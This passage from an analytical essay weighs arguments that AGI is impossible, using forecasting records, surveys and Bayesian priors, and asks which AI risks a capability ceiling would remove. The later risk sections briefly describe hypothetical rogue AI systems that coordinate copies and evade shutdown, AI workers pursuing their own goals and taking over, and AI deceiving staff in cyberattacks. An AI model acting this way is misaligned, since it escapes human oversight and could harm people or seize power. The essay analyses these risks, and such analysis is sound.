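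Landgrebe and Smith go further. They argue that practical intelligence, which works below the level of consciousness and guides most of what we do, is out of reach because "no pertinent training data could ever be made available". But a skill can be recorded even if the person who has it can't describe it. A cook can't say how hard to grip an egg, but a glove with pressure sensors can record it, and a robot can learn from its own attempts. Go players couldn't explain "good shape" either, and AlphaGo learned it from their games. Such data is expensive to collect, as Dettmers emphasises, which is a good reason to expect robots to improve more slowly than software. To show that the data could never be made available, Landgrebe and Smith would have to explain why nobody can measure what skilled people do, and the fact that people do it unconsciously doesn't explain that.

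Driving depends heavily on unconscious skill and takes place among other people in changing conditions. Yet Kapoor and colleagues, who tend not to exaggerate what AI can do, describe self-driving cars as safer than human drivers. Driving is easier than housework in one important way, because a car should avoid touching things, while a household robot has to touch nearly everything. The success of self-driving cars therefore doesn't mean that robot housekeepers are close, but it makes it harder to believe that practical skill in general is beyond machines.

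### What forecasters expected

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people to forecast a wide range of events, including progress in AI. Some were experts in the relevant fields and others were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events. One question was when an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. AI did so in July 2025. The table gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what actually happened, as reported in the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

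| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-level performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups of forecasters underestimated all four outcomes, so they clearly expected slower progress than they got. A single outcome with a probability of 2.3% could still happen by chance, and the four errors aren't independent, because faster progress in language models would raise all of these scores together. By early 2026, the mathematician Daniel Litt was treating Olympiad gold as the baseline for every leading model, in Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*.

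The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. They expected machines to capture 0.32 to 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the real figure was 0.01 million. So general doubt about technology doesn't explain why they underestimated AI.

These forecasts concerned dates, so their errors are evidence about the speed of progress and only indirectly about impossibility. Claims that AI could not do particular tasks provide more direct evidence, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, observed that many prominent ones had quickly proved false. That is a reason to be suspicious of the next such claim, especially if it comes without an argument. But the people who were most bullish about AI in the past are not necessarily right about the distant future. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy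 on short-term questions and their views on long-term risks.

Some sceptical positions include no testable forecast. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calls it an "unfounded assumption" that learning and intelligence are computable. If intelligence is something beyond what a system can do, no proof or test score could count against this view.

| Position | What it predicted | Status in December 2026 |
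|---|---|---|
| Lucas | A consistent machine can never produce its own Gödel sentence as true | Untouched, but no useful work depends on it |
| Penrose | Computers lack the understanding behind mathematical insight | Refuted if insight means finding deep proofs; untestable if it means an inner grasp of them |
| Dreyfus | Computers cannot acquire skills that nobody can state as rules | Refuted, by AlphaGo in 2016 |
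| Roli and colleagues | Algorithms cannot find new uses for things | Refuted in mathematics; untouched for robots handling unfamiliar objects |
| Searle | A program could behave perfectly and still understand nothing | Untestable by performance |
| Bender | Nobody has good grounds for assuming that intelligence is computable | Untestable unless it rules out some behaviour |
| Landgrebe and Smith, on new material | Machines cannot cope with token sequences absent from their training data | Refuted as worded |
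| Landgrebe and Smith, on AGI | No machine will ever have general intelligence | Untouched; work in open, changing settings is the relevant test |
| van Rooij and colleagues | AI built in the next few decades will not be like a human mind | Untouched, since a machine can prove theorems without thinking like a person |
| Marcus | Scaling up language models will not be enough for AGI | Untouched; open-ended work remains weak, and developers have added other methods |
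| Dettmers | From December 2025, scaling has perhaps one or two years left | Untouched so far; the longer deadline is December 2027 |

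## How much probability to give to impossibility

Nobody has proved that AGI is impossible, but some of the claims that it is remain unrefuted. Anyone who thinks that AGI already exists can set the weight on impossibility at zero. Everyone else has to choose a number and combine it with their other expectations:

chance of AGI by a date = (1 − weight on impossibility) × (chance by that date if AGI is possible)

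Suppose a forecaster thinks that AGI, if possible, has a 60% chance of arriving by 2050. If the forecaster gives impossibility a 10% probability, the overall chance is 54%, and if they give it 20%, the overall chance is 48%. The probability given to impossibility matters most for distant dates. If AGI is almost certain to arrive by the year 3000 if it is possible at all, nearly all the remaining doubt is about whether it is possible.

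### Counting the years of failure

Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, provides a method for setting the weight. He defines AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than a human would cost. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth conference that founded the field of AI. Each year this person learns only how much effort is going into AI and whether AGI has arrived. Davidson asks what probability this person could reasonably give to AGI arriving by 2036.

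In the simplest version of Davidson's model, each year is a trial with the same chance of success. Nobody knows that chance, so each failure is a reason to lower the estimate. The forecaster has to choose an estimate for the first year and decide how firmly to hold to it. Davidson measures this firmness in "virtual successes", imaginary successes counted before the first trial. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) gives an example with a first-year chance of 1/100. After 100 failures, a forecaster with one virtual success lowers the estimate to 1/200, but a forecaster with ten lowers it only to 1/110.

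Davidson mostly uses one. With a first-year chance of 1/100, the rule after *n* failures is then

chance of success next year = 1 / (100 + *n*)

The first year fails with probability 99/100, the second with probability 100/101, and so on. To get the chance that all 64 years to the end of 2020 fail, multiply these together. Almost everything cancels:

99/100 × 100/101 × … × 162/163 = 99/163 ≈ 0.61

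As *n* grows, the chance of unbroken failure shrinks towards zero, so the model implies that AGI will arrive eventually if people keep trying. A forecaster who suspects that AGI is impossible has to add this as a separate hypothesis. Suppose they give it 20% in 1956. If AGI is impossible, 64 failures are certain. If it is possible, they have a probability of 0.61. By Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, the weight on impossibility at the end of 2020 is

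0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.61) ≈ 0.29

The chance of AGI by 2036 falls too. If AGI is possible, the chance of achieving it in the next 16 years is 1 − 163/179, or 8.9%. Multiplying by the 71% chance that AGI is possible gives 6.3%.

So 64 years of failure raise the weight on impossibility only from 20% to 29%, and later failures add little. If there were still no AGI at the end of 2100, the same calculation would give 38%. It would take about 3,500 years of failure to reach 90%.

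### Why early optimism makes failure look worse

The result depends heavily on the first-year chance. Davidson's table, with an added column for the forecaster's original expected wait, shows the results when the initial probability of impossibility is 20%.

| First-year chance | Years until AGI was as likely as not, if possible | AGI by 2036, no weight on impossibility | AGI by 2036, 20% initial weight | Weight on impossibility in 2020 |
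|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 | 999 | 1.5% | 1.2% | 21% |
| 1/300 | 299 | 4.2% | 3.2% | 23% |
| 1/100 | 99 | 8.9% | 6.3% | 29% |
| 1/50 | 49 | 12% | 7.9% | 37% |
| 1/20 | 19 | 16% | 7.7% | 52% |
| 1/10 | 9 | 18% | 5.9% | 67% |

If AGI is possible and its first-year chance is 1/10, the probability of 64 failures is only 9/73, or 0.12. The weight on impossibility therefore rises to 67%. The forecaster in the last row starts far more optimistic than the one in the third row, but ends up giving AGI by 2036 a lower chance.

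A search for lost keys works the same way. An empty kitchen table is strong evidence that the keys aren't in the house if you were sure that's where they would be, but weak evidence if they could be in any room. Similarly, someone who expected AGI to be easy has to explain why it didn't arrive, and impossibility is one explanation. Another is that AGI is possible but harder than they thought, which the model also allows for. In the last row, the chance of success in the next year, if AGI is possible, has fallen from 1/10 to 1/74.

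Davidson thinks the failures up to 2020 shouldn't move anyone so far towards impossibility. He calls this a strong reason to prefer first-year chances below 1/20, and a weak reason to prefer chances below 1/100. He also has other grounds for low first-year chances, so he isn't just choosing the premise to avoid the conclusion. Ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first few years, and he settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100 after comparing AGI with earlier technologies and famous mathematical conjectures. Within that range, the weight on impossibility never rises above 29%.

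The weight on impossibility also depends on when the trials begin. Davidson considers starting in 2000, roughly when the computing power needed to run a human brain first became affordable. If AGI was impossible on the computers of 1970, the failure to build it then is no evidence that it can't be built at all. Starting in 2000 leaves 20 failures, and with a first-year chance of 1/100 the weight rises only from 20% to 23%. But Davidson also tried counting trials by growth in computing power instead of by years, and some of those versions raised the weight more, in one case to 50%. Seventy years of failed attempts are therefore some evidence that AGI is impossible, but the strength of that evidence depends on how soon AGI should have arrived if it were possible.

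### Counting milestones

The person in isolation learns only that AGI has not arrived, so they would treat a year in which AI learned to prove theorems the same as a year with no progress. Davidson warns that his model leaves out evidence of how close AI is to AGI and how fast it is getting there, and that some people will consider this the most important evidence.

In 2021 he expected such evidence to lower the probability of AGI in the next few years, because the systems of the time were so far from it. He calculated that if AGI had not arrived by 2025, his central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 would fall from 8.0% to 4.6%, partly because fewer years would be left. Over those years AI improved enough to win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad, but a forecaster who applied the model mechanically would have become less confident that AGI would arrive by 2036.

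Bayes' theorem can handle partial progress as well. The forecaster has to ask how likely a milestone was if AGI is impossible, and how likely it was if AGI is possible. Suppose the weight on impossibility is 20%, and the milestone had a 5% chance if AGI is impossible and a 60% chance otherwise. When a machine reaches the milestone, the weight becomes

(0.2 × 0.05) / (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 0.02

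The fall from 20% to 2% is much larger than the rise from 64 years of failure, but it depends on the milestone having been unlikely if AGI is impossible. These numbers are illustrative. The table shows how the result changes as we vary the chance of reaching the milestone if AGI is impossible, keeping the chance if AGI is possible at 60%.

| Chance of the milestone if AGI is impossible | Weight after a machine reaches it | Weight if no machine reaches it in time |
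|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 37% |
| 20% | 8% | 33% |
| 40% | 14% | 27% |
| 60% | 20% | 20% |

In the last row nothing changes, because the milestone was equally likely either way. Anyone whose doubts rest on Searle's Chinese room is in this position, since that argument is compatible with any achievement. The first row describes a sceptic who made a risky prediction. Their case loses most of its strength if a machine reaches the milestone by the deadline, but gains a good deal if none does.

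The difficult part is deciding what a theory of impossibility predicted. After AI has proved a famous theorem, a sceptic can easily say that mathematics was always going to be easy, and an optimist can just as easily say that every sceptic had ruled it out. What people wrote beforehand is a better guide, but few of them gave probabilities, so a forecaster still has to use judgement.

It also helps to divide the probability of impossibility among the different arguments for it. Suppose a forecaster's 20% consists of 5% for the view that machines lack the insight that deep mathematics requires, as Penrose argued, and 15% for the view that they can't cope with open, changing situations, as Landgrebe and Smith argue. The forecaster gives AI a 5% chance of proving the Riemann hypothesis if the first view is right, and a 60% chance if the second is right or if AGI is possible. If AI then proves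 it, the probability of the first view falls from 5% to about 0.4%, and that of the second rises from 15% to almost 16%. The total probability of impossibility falls only from 20% to about 16%, even though the first view has been almost ruled out.

Related milestones shouldn't each count in full. Two independent results like the one in the first row would lower the weight on impossibility from 20% to 2% and then to 0.2%. But a model that can solve one hard research problem can probably solve others, so a second success is weaker evidence than the first. Even hundreds of solved mathematical problems are mostly evidence of mathematical ability. If a machine ran a business well for a year, in a changing market and without help, that would be evidence of different abilities.

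### Surveys that offered "never" as an answer

Forecasters can also look at how much probability other people give to impossibility. Most surveys ask when AGI will arrive, but a few let respondents answer "never".

In 2006 the organisers of a conference at Dartmouth College, held for the fiftieth anniversary of the original meeting there, polled the audience. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports some of the results. One question was when, at the earliest, machines would be able to "simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". Of the 123 people who answered, 50 (41%) chose "never" and another 41% chose more than 50 years.

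The same audience was also asked when people would understand the brain's architecture well enough to create a machine simulation of human thought, and a smaller share, 14%, said "never". The phrase "every other aspect" in the first question may have made people think of emotion or consciousness, so some of those who answered "never" to that question might well have accepted that a machine could do any job.

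Müller and Bostrom ran their own survey in 2012 and 2013. They avoided the term AGI and asked about machines that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of such machines existing. For each, they could choose any year up to 5000 or tick a box marked "never". They were asked to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so their answers should exclude the risk of war and other catastrophes.

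"Never" meant something different at each of the three probability levels. Someone who ticked it at the 90% level might still think such machines will probably arrive, but with a probability below 90%.

| Where the respondent ticked "never" | Number out of 170 | What this implies about the chance that such machines never arrive |
|---|---|---|
| 10% mark | 2 (1.2%) | More than 90% |
| 50% mark | 7 (4.1%) | More than 50% |
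| 90% mark | 28 (16.5%) | More than 10% |

About one respondent in six gave "never" a probability above 10%, but only seven thought it more likely than not. The median year for the 90% mark, 2075, is based only on respondents who named a year. It would have been later if Müller and Bostrom had counted the 28 "never" answers as later than every date.

The sample was not representative of AI researchers. Of the 549 people invited, 31% replied. The response rate was 65% among people who had attended conferences on AGI and its risks, but 10% among members of the Greek association for AI. The answers also don't fit together well. In a question about promising research approaches, 17.8% of respondents, or about 30 people, ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim", but at least 23 of them did not tick "never" at the 50% mark. They either contradicted themselves, skipped the later question,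 or read one of the two questions in an unexpected way.

### The LEAP panel

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives more recent forecasts. They come from the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, people in industry and policy, and superforecasters. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panellists would agree that AGI exists. The median answer was 80% among both experts and superforecasters.

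The definition was demanding. It required a commercially available system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, judged by 2025 performance, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation that is not mainly physical. The system also had to cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. A system that only matched an ordinary worker in each of these occupations would be AGI by many definitions but not by this one.

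It would be a mistake to read the remaining 20% as the median expert's weight on impossibility. It also covers these possibilities:

- AGI arrives after 2100.
- A system arrives that meets the definition, but most panellists don't agree that it does.
- A catastrophe, such as a nuclear war or a pandemic, ends the research.
- Governments or companies decide not to build AGI, or not to sell it.
- Machines reach the level of ordinary professionals in everything but never beat the best tenth, or remain too expensive.

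A good part of the probability that AGI won't arrive before 2100 is probably the chance that it arrives later. If the panel agrees that AGI exists before 2100, the median expert expects this to happen in 2050, with a 25% chance that it happens after 2065. Someone who held all these median views would put a 20% chance on it happening between 2065 and 2100. It would be strange for that person to think the chance drops to zero in 2101.

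The panel may also be expecting AGI too late. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would complete software tasks of up to 3.4 hours with 80% reliability. By 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR had already measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. If AGI comes sooner than the panel thinks, less of the 20% should go to later arrival, but this doesn't show how to divide the rest. The 20% also isn't a strict upper limit on the weight to give impossibility, since most panellists might one day agree that AGI exists and be wrong.

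An earlier LEAP question shows how a survey can hide doubts about progress. In 2025 the institute described three scenarios for the end of 2030 and asked what percentage of panellists would choose each as the best match for what had happened. In the slowest scenario, AI could handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. It could also produce a song as good as a major label's, and robots could load a dishwasher in some homes. Critics objected that this scenario was already ambitious and that there was no slower option.

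An author of the institute's survey report, speaking personally, replied that respondents only had to pick the closest match, so anyone who expected less progress could choose the slowest scenario. That is a reasonable defence of the question, but it means the answers can't distinguish respondents who expected AI to stall in 2025 from those who expected steady improvement and useful household robots. The software part of the slowest scenario looks less ambitious in hindsight, since METR was already trying to measure tasks longer than 16 hours by May 2026, but respondents who doubted it in 2025 had no way to say so.

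The critics also found that the institute had misreported the results. It had written that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the fastest scenario, but experts had predicted that 23% of the panel would choose it, which is not a probability. Someone who is sure that 60% of a town will vote for a new bridge thinks the bridge is almost certain to be approved, not that it has a 60% chance. The institute corrected the wording. The 2026 question about AGI avoids this confusion because the answer is a probability, although the question is still about the panel's opinion and not directly about AGI.

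Estimates of small probabilities are especially sensitive to how the question is asked. In a 2023 survey by the same institute, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when respondents answered in percentages. It was 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples of other unlikely events for comparison. If a survey ever asks directly for the probability that advanced AI is impossible, a median of 3% or 5% may depend heavily on the format.

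### Choosing a weight

Davidson gave impossibility an initial weight of about 10% in his central estimate and 20% in his most conservative one. The 10% includes an allowance for the possibility that AGI requires so many separate breakthroughs that a century of effort would have almost no chance of producing it. His weight on strict impossibility must therefore have been lower.

Even in 2021, impossibility explained only a small part of his doubt about AGI this century. His central estimate gave an 80% chance of no AGI by 2100, and most of that 80% came from his expectation that AGI would be hard. A forecaster can thus strongly doubt that AGI will arrive soon while giving hardly any probability to its being impossible.

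Davidson kept the weight on impossibility low for two main reasons. Most experts think AGI is feasible in principle, and humans show that something can have general intelligence. He contrasts AGI with turning lead into gold by alchemy, which would deserve a much higher initial weight on impossibility. The example of humans is stronger evidence against impossibility in principle than against impossibility in practice.

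There is still a case for giving impossibility some probability, because researchers might yet discover a limit that nobody has thought of. One respondent to Müller and Bostrom's survey, whose remarks appear in PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments*, compared AI with the mathematician David Hilbert's hope of mechanising mathematics, which looked much more plausible in 1900 than in 1935, after Gödel had published his theorem. The respondent didn't think the theorem was a barrier to AI, but took it as an example of how a barrier can come "from an unexpected direction".

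A forecaster who gives impossibility a probability of exactly zero could also never change their mind, even after a thousand years of failed attempts to build AGI, because Bayes' theorem multiplies the starting probability and zero times anything is zero. A sceptic who starts at 100% could never change their mind either, and would have to deny that any machine was AGI, whatever it did.

Someone who starts from Davidson's 10% and divides it in the same proportions as in the Riemann example would now be at about 8%. Much of that would be for the view that machines can't cope with open, changing situations, because the results in mathematics barely test that view. Since Davidson's 10% also allowed for AGI being merely very hard, a few per cent seems reasonable for strict impossibility, with most of it on impossibility in practice. The years of failure are too weak as evidence to justify a much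 higher probability, so a forecaster who wants one needs an argument for a limit that survives the objections to the existing arguments.

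## Which outcomes a ceiling removes and which it leaves

A ceiling on AI's capabilities permanently removes any effect that would require more capable machines, while slower progress only postpones it. Suppose superintelligence would arrive in 2040 at the present pace, with a 10% chance of wiping out humanity soon afterwards. If progress ran at half that pace from the end of 2026, superintelligence would arrive in about 2053. The chance that it wipes us out by 2045 would fall from 10% to zero, but the eventual chance would still be 10%. If a ceiling ruled out superintelligence, both chances would be zero.

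A delay might still lower the 10%, because people could use the extra years to make the technology safer. In the Forecasting Research Institute's May and June 2026 survey, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk by leaving society less time to adapt. But a delay helps only if people use it well, while a ceiling would protect them from superintelligence even if they did nothing.

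### Five worlds

The computer scientists Aaronson and Barak described five extreme futures in their 2023 blog post *Five Worlds of AI*. They gave no probabilities and expected that the real future might be a mixture of these.

| World | What AI is like | What happens to people | Would a ceiling below human level exclude it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Fizzle | Runs out of steam fairly soon | Limited effects, both good and bad | No |
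| Futurama | Does many experts' tasks cheaply, some of them superhumanly, but remains a tool | A change as large as the industrial revolution, and mostly good | No |
| AI-Dystopia | Much as in Futurama | A change just as large, but for the worse, with mass surveillance, job losses and a tiny rich elite | No |
| Singularia | Improves itself without needing human data or hardware, and pursues goals in the physical world | AI treats us kindly and gives us unlimited abundance | Yes |
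| Paperclipalypse | Much as in Singularia | AI is hostile or indifferent to us, and we die out | Yes |

Aaronson and Barak's AI-Fizzle scenario doesn't require AGI to be impossible. They compare it to nuclear power, which many people think fell short of its early promise for political reasons. They also suggest that the cost of making AI more capable and reliable might rise so steeply that humans remain the better choice for most jobs. An AI worth far more than it costs might then always be a couple of decades away, like nuclear fusion.

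A ceiling doesn't guarantee AI-Fizzle either. The forum LessWrong defines AI-Fizzle partly by its effects, which must stay smaller than those of the industrial revolution or the computer revolution. This definition excludes the other four worlds. A ceiling limits what machines can do, but the size of their effects also depends on how many people use them and for what. In Futurama, AI easily passes the Turing test, proves hard theorems and makes entertaining films and convincing fakes. AI could already prove hard theorems by December 2026, so even if it never improves again, we could end up in Futurama or AI-Dystopia.

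On the forecasting site Metaculus, 245 people have answered *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024), which covers the period to 2050. A snapshot of the forecasts gave Futurama 29.9%, AI-Dystopia 26.3% and Singularia 18.3%. Futurama and AI-Dystopia, the two worlds where AI has large effects without AGI, therefore received more than half of the probability. The low total for Singularia and Paperclipalypse is harder to interpret, because no one would survive Paperclipalypse to reward a correct forecast of it.

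### Three heights for a ceiling

A ceiling excludes Singularia and Paperclipalypse. It might also reduce the harms that remain possible, by an amount that depends on how high the ceiling is. The table gives rough judgements for three possible heights.

| | The level of December 2026 | Expert level, but only on tasks with checkable answers | Human level at all cognitive tasks, but no superintelligence |
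|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Continues, and spreads as AI gets cheaper | Grows, especially where it depends on technical skill | Criminals and hostile states can have as much skilled help as they can afford |
| Cyberattacks | Serious, but defenders have time to catch up | Long automated campaigns; the outcome depends on who gets the best tools first | The same, with better planning and deception of staff |
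| Jobs | Routine desk work shrinks for years as firms adopt AI | Programming and similar work is mostly automated | Any desk job is at risk |
| Concentration of power | Mass surveillance becomes cheap | Owners of the best systems gain, unless free ones are nearly as good | Rulers and companies could do without most of their human staff |
| Loss of control | Mostly accidents that people can contain | Rogue programs that spread and are hard to shut down | An organised takeover is possible |
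| Extinction | Very unlikely | Unlikely, and mainly through human misuse | Less likely than with superintelligence, but possible |

A ceiling at the level of December 2026 would stop the best systems from improving, but they could still get cheaper and reach more people. Models that anyone can download would eventually catch up with the best private ones. People could then remove the safeguards from a model as capable as any that would ever exist. This would be a serious danger, because OpenAI already rates Astra's cybersecurity abilities as "critical".

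Defenders would benefit from the ceiling too. A given AI system can find only a limited number of flaws in a piece of software, and the software's owners can use the same system to find and repair them first. The danger might therefore peak within a few years and then decline, if hospitals and water companies install the repairs.

Effects on jobs would also continue after progress stopped, because firms take years to reorganise their work around a new technology. Kurtenbach (2026), in *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*, quotes Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), calling AI's effect on employment "a slow moving tsunami". She said it would affect around 40% of jobs over time and that some of the impact was already visible. The 40% includes jobs that AI improves as well as those it downgrades or eliminates, so it isn't a forecast of unemployment.

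Surveillance needs little more than the AI we have. To read all its citizens' messages, a government needs AI that can process a huge amount of text, but that AI doesn't have to be exceptionally intelligent. Taking control of the world is far harder, and machines that do poorly on long, open-ended projects probably couldn't do it.

### The same capability with different results

Two of the five scenarios in the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) have almost the same level of AI capability, which makes them useful for considering a ceiling at the second height. In both, AI outperforms experts at work with checkable results, such as software engineering and cybersecurity, and writes nearly all code. Skilled people remain better at strategy, negotiation and other open-ended tasks.

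The first of the two, "Slow Burn", is the mildest of the five. Progress slows after 2028 because developers run short of computing power and specialised data, and current designs reach their limits. A market fall that year closes many start-ups and holds back UK growth, but doesn't cause a recession. Most job losses are among junior staff and people who do routine work, particularly in software, customer service and accountancy. Many office workers spend their days managing several AI agents, checking on them from time to time.

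AI still does harm in "Slow Burn". Hostile states use agents to argue with voters online before elections, and fake media undermine people's trust in what they see. Many young people depend on AI companions for friendship, therapy and romance. Cyberattacks are common, but defenders generally keep up because AI helps them fix weaknesses and write safer software.

In "Open Frontier", the other scenario, downloadable models are nearly as good as private ones, and attackers generally outpace defenders. AI can automate weeks-long hacking campaigns. Rogue systems occasionally gather resources, coordinate many copies of themselves and evade attempts to shut them down. Firms in the most exposed industries lay off many junior staff and some middle managers. The Office scores both scenarios 1 out of 5 for capability, but it gives "Slow Burn" 4 for security and "Open Frontier" 2. Labour displacement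 scores 1 in "Slow Burn" and 3 in "Open Frontier".

The Office invented these stories to test policies, and it doesn't estimate how likely they are. They show only that experts found both outcomes plausible at the same level of capability. Neither story assumes a permanent ceiling, and the Office warns that slow progress could leave institutions unprepared for a later breakthrough. But if both outcomes are plausible, someone who knew that AI would never get beyond checkable tasks still couldn't tell whether the harms would be mild or severe.

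### Many copies of a capable worker

A ceiling at human level would allow AGI but not superintelligence. That limit is only partly reassuring, because people can copy a program and may be able to run it faster than a human thinks.

Suppose a company runs a million copies of an AI worker at ten times human speed. A person works about 40 of the 168 hours in a week, while a program can work all of them, which is 4.2 times as many. The copies would do as much work as

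1,000,000 × 10 × 4.2 = 42 million people

or nearly as many as work in Germany. Each copy would get through 42 years of full-time work in a single year. If a copy at human speed needs 1 kilowatt, and running it ten times as fast takes ten times the power, the million copies would use 10 gigawatts. That is less than a tenth of what the International Energy Agency expects data centres to use in 2030.

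Large numbers of fast machines can't make up for every limit on a single machine. A million average chess players who vote on each move won't play as well as Magnus Carlsen, and identical copies may all make the same mistake. Faster thinking also doesn't make crops grow faster. But organisations of ordinary people can build airliners and run countries, which no single person could do, and a company of AI workers could recruit instantly and share whatever one of them learned. If we count a million cooperating copies as one system, that system might even be a superintelligence. To rule out the effects of superintelligence, a sceptic therefore has to show that there is a limit on what groups of machines can do, as well as on what each machine can do.

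Human-level AI could also concentrate power more than any earlier technology. Dictators have always depended on officials, soldiers and police officers, any of whom might disobey. In Aaronson and Barak's AI-Dystopia scenario, AI removes "the ability of humans to refuse or subvert orders". Machines that can do those people's jobs would be enough for this, even without superintelligence. A government could replace its clerks and analysts much sooner than its soldiers and police officers, whose physical work would require far better robots.

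The copies might also pursue goals of their own. People of ordinary intelligence have seized control of countries with enough organised, loyal followers, and a large group of AI workers with a shared aim might do the same. Humans would have a better chance of stopping them than of stopping a superintelligence, because they could understand the AIs' plans and might notice their mistakes. Extinction would be less likely for the same reason, but a ceiling at human level would not rule it out.

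The effect on jobs would again depend on more than capability. The Government Office for Science has two scenarios in which AI matches an average human at most cognitive tasks. In "Augmented Growth", people still review the work and deal with clients, and unemployment remains stable. In "Transformation Economy", firms remove people from most of these tasks, unemployment reaches recession levels, and only half of those who lose their jobs find another.

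### Whether regulation would still matter

Aaronson and Barak write that regulation is "not terribly important" in AI-Fizzle. That is reasonable for the world they describe, because a technology with little effect needs few rules. But it isn't true of every world with a ceiling. If a ceiling leaves us in Futurama or AI-Dystopia, they recommend regulation to stop a few companies or governments from gaining too much power, and suggest that AI might need trials before mass release, as drugs do.

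The height of the ceiling matters here too. In 2023, a fizzle "fairly soon" would have left the world with systems not much better than GPT-4. The systems of 2026 can do much more damage. In June 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, the US government ordered foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, suspended. Officials evidently thought existing systems were capable enough to need control.

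Cyber-enabled crime also already causes large losses, nearly $21 billion in 2025 according to the FBI, about twice the $10.3 billion of 2022. Nobody knows how much of the increase AI caused, but experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expect losses to keep rising even if AI progresses slowly. Their median forecast for 2031 is $46 billion if progress is slow up to 2030 and $70 billion if it is rapid. By these forecasts, about half of the increase from 2025 expected with rapid progress would also occur with slow progress.

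The same experts gave a median probability of 62% that by 2050 AI will cause at least one disaster that kills 50 or more people or does $100 billion of damage. They most often expected it to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Neither requires AGI, and the cruise ship that ran onto a sandbank in 1995 did so after its crew put too much trust in a far simpler machine.

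If a ceiling made superintelligence impossible, nobody would need a treaty against building it. Laws on fraud, safety testing and liability would still be useful, and they might work better because regulators could catch up with a technology that had stopped changing. Before dropping their precautions, governments would also have to know that AI had reached a ceiling and not a long stall, which would look the same.

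### What a ceiling would cost

A ceiling would itself do harm, because investors have spent large sums on the assumption that AI will keep improving. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports Bloomberg's October 2026 count of commitments by Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, which comprise $1.3 trillion in future leases and $1.9 trillion in other orders. Some of the leases run for 30 years, so a company might still be paying in the 2050s for a building it ordered in 2026. Alphabet and Meta are already spending more cash than they bring in.

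The companies wouldn't lose the whole $3 trillion. Some of the money isn't for data centres, and existing AI systems would keep earning revenue. Data centres for training new models would be most at risk, since there would be little reason to train a larger model that could do no more than the last one. Prices would probably fall as well, because no company could stay ahead of its rivals with a more capable system.

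Large losses are possible even if AI keeps improving. The research firm Gartner (2026) warned that more than $3.5 trillion of spending on AI infrastructure could be at risk of write-downs by the end of 2030 if spending continues at its current pace. According to *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself* (Hong, 2026), Gartner calculates that data-centre owners would need $8.5 trillion of revenue through 2030 but expects them to receive at most $3.6 trillion. The $8.5 trillion includes a 12% return on investment, so part of the gap is missing profit rather than lost money. Gartner bases its forecast on a shortage of revenue rather than a halt in AI progress, and a ceiling would presumably make the shortage worse.

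Bondholders would share the losses. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that the Bank of England estimates the largest technology companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, about 8% of all bonds from financially sound companies. If the borrowers got into trouble, those bonds would lose value.

In October 2026 the IMF described a scenario, which it stresses is not a forecast, in which AI or the profits from it fall far short of expectations. Investment in the United States drops, Asian exports suffer, share prices crash, and global growth in 2028 is up to 1.3 percentage points lower, according to 凤凰网's Chinese-language article *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026). For comparison, the IMF expects the world economy to grow by 3.4% in 2027. In January it had estimated that a fall in AI investment and technology shares would lower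 growth by 0.4 points, as fnnews (2026) reported. The two scenarios may differ in other ways, but the world has certainly invested more in AI since then.

Investors who wrongly believed in a ceiling could cause a crash like this, but that would be a stall, and progress could resume once they regained confidence. With a real ceiling, the lost benefits would never arrive. In "Augmented Growth", the Government Office for Science suggests that the economy could grow by as much as a third over the 2030s. In its fastest scenario, AI compresses decades of scientific discoveries into years. A ceiling that stopped a machine from taking over the world might also stop it from curing a disease that human researchers never will.

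### Adding a ceiling to a forecast

The formula for the chance of AGI also works for any other outcome that a ceiling would exclude. If a forecaster gives a probability *w* to such a ceiling, then

chance of the outcome = (1 − *w*) × (chance if there is no such ceiling)

If the chance without a ceiling is 10%, the results are:

| Weight on the ceiling (*w*) | Chance of the outcome |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
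| 3% | 9.7% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 50% | 5% |
| 90% | 1% |

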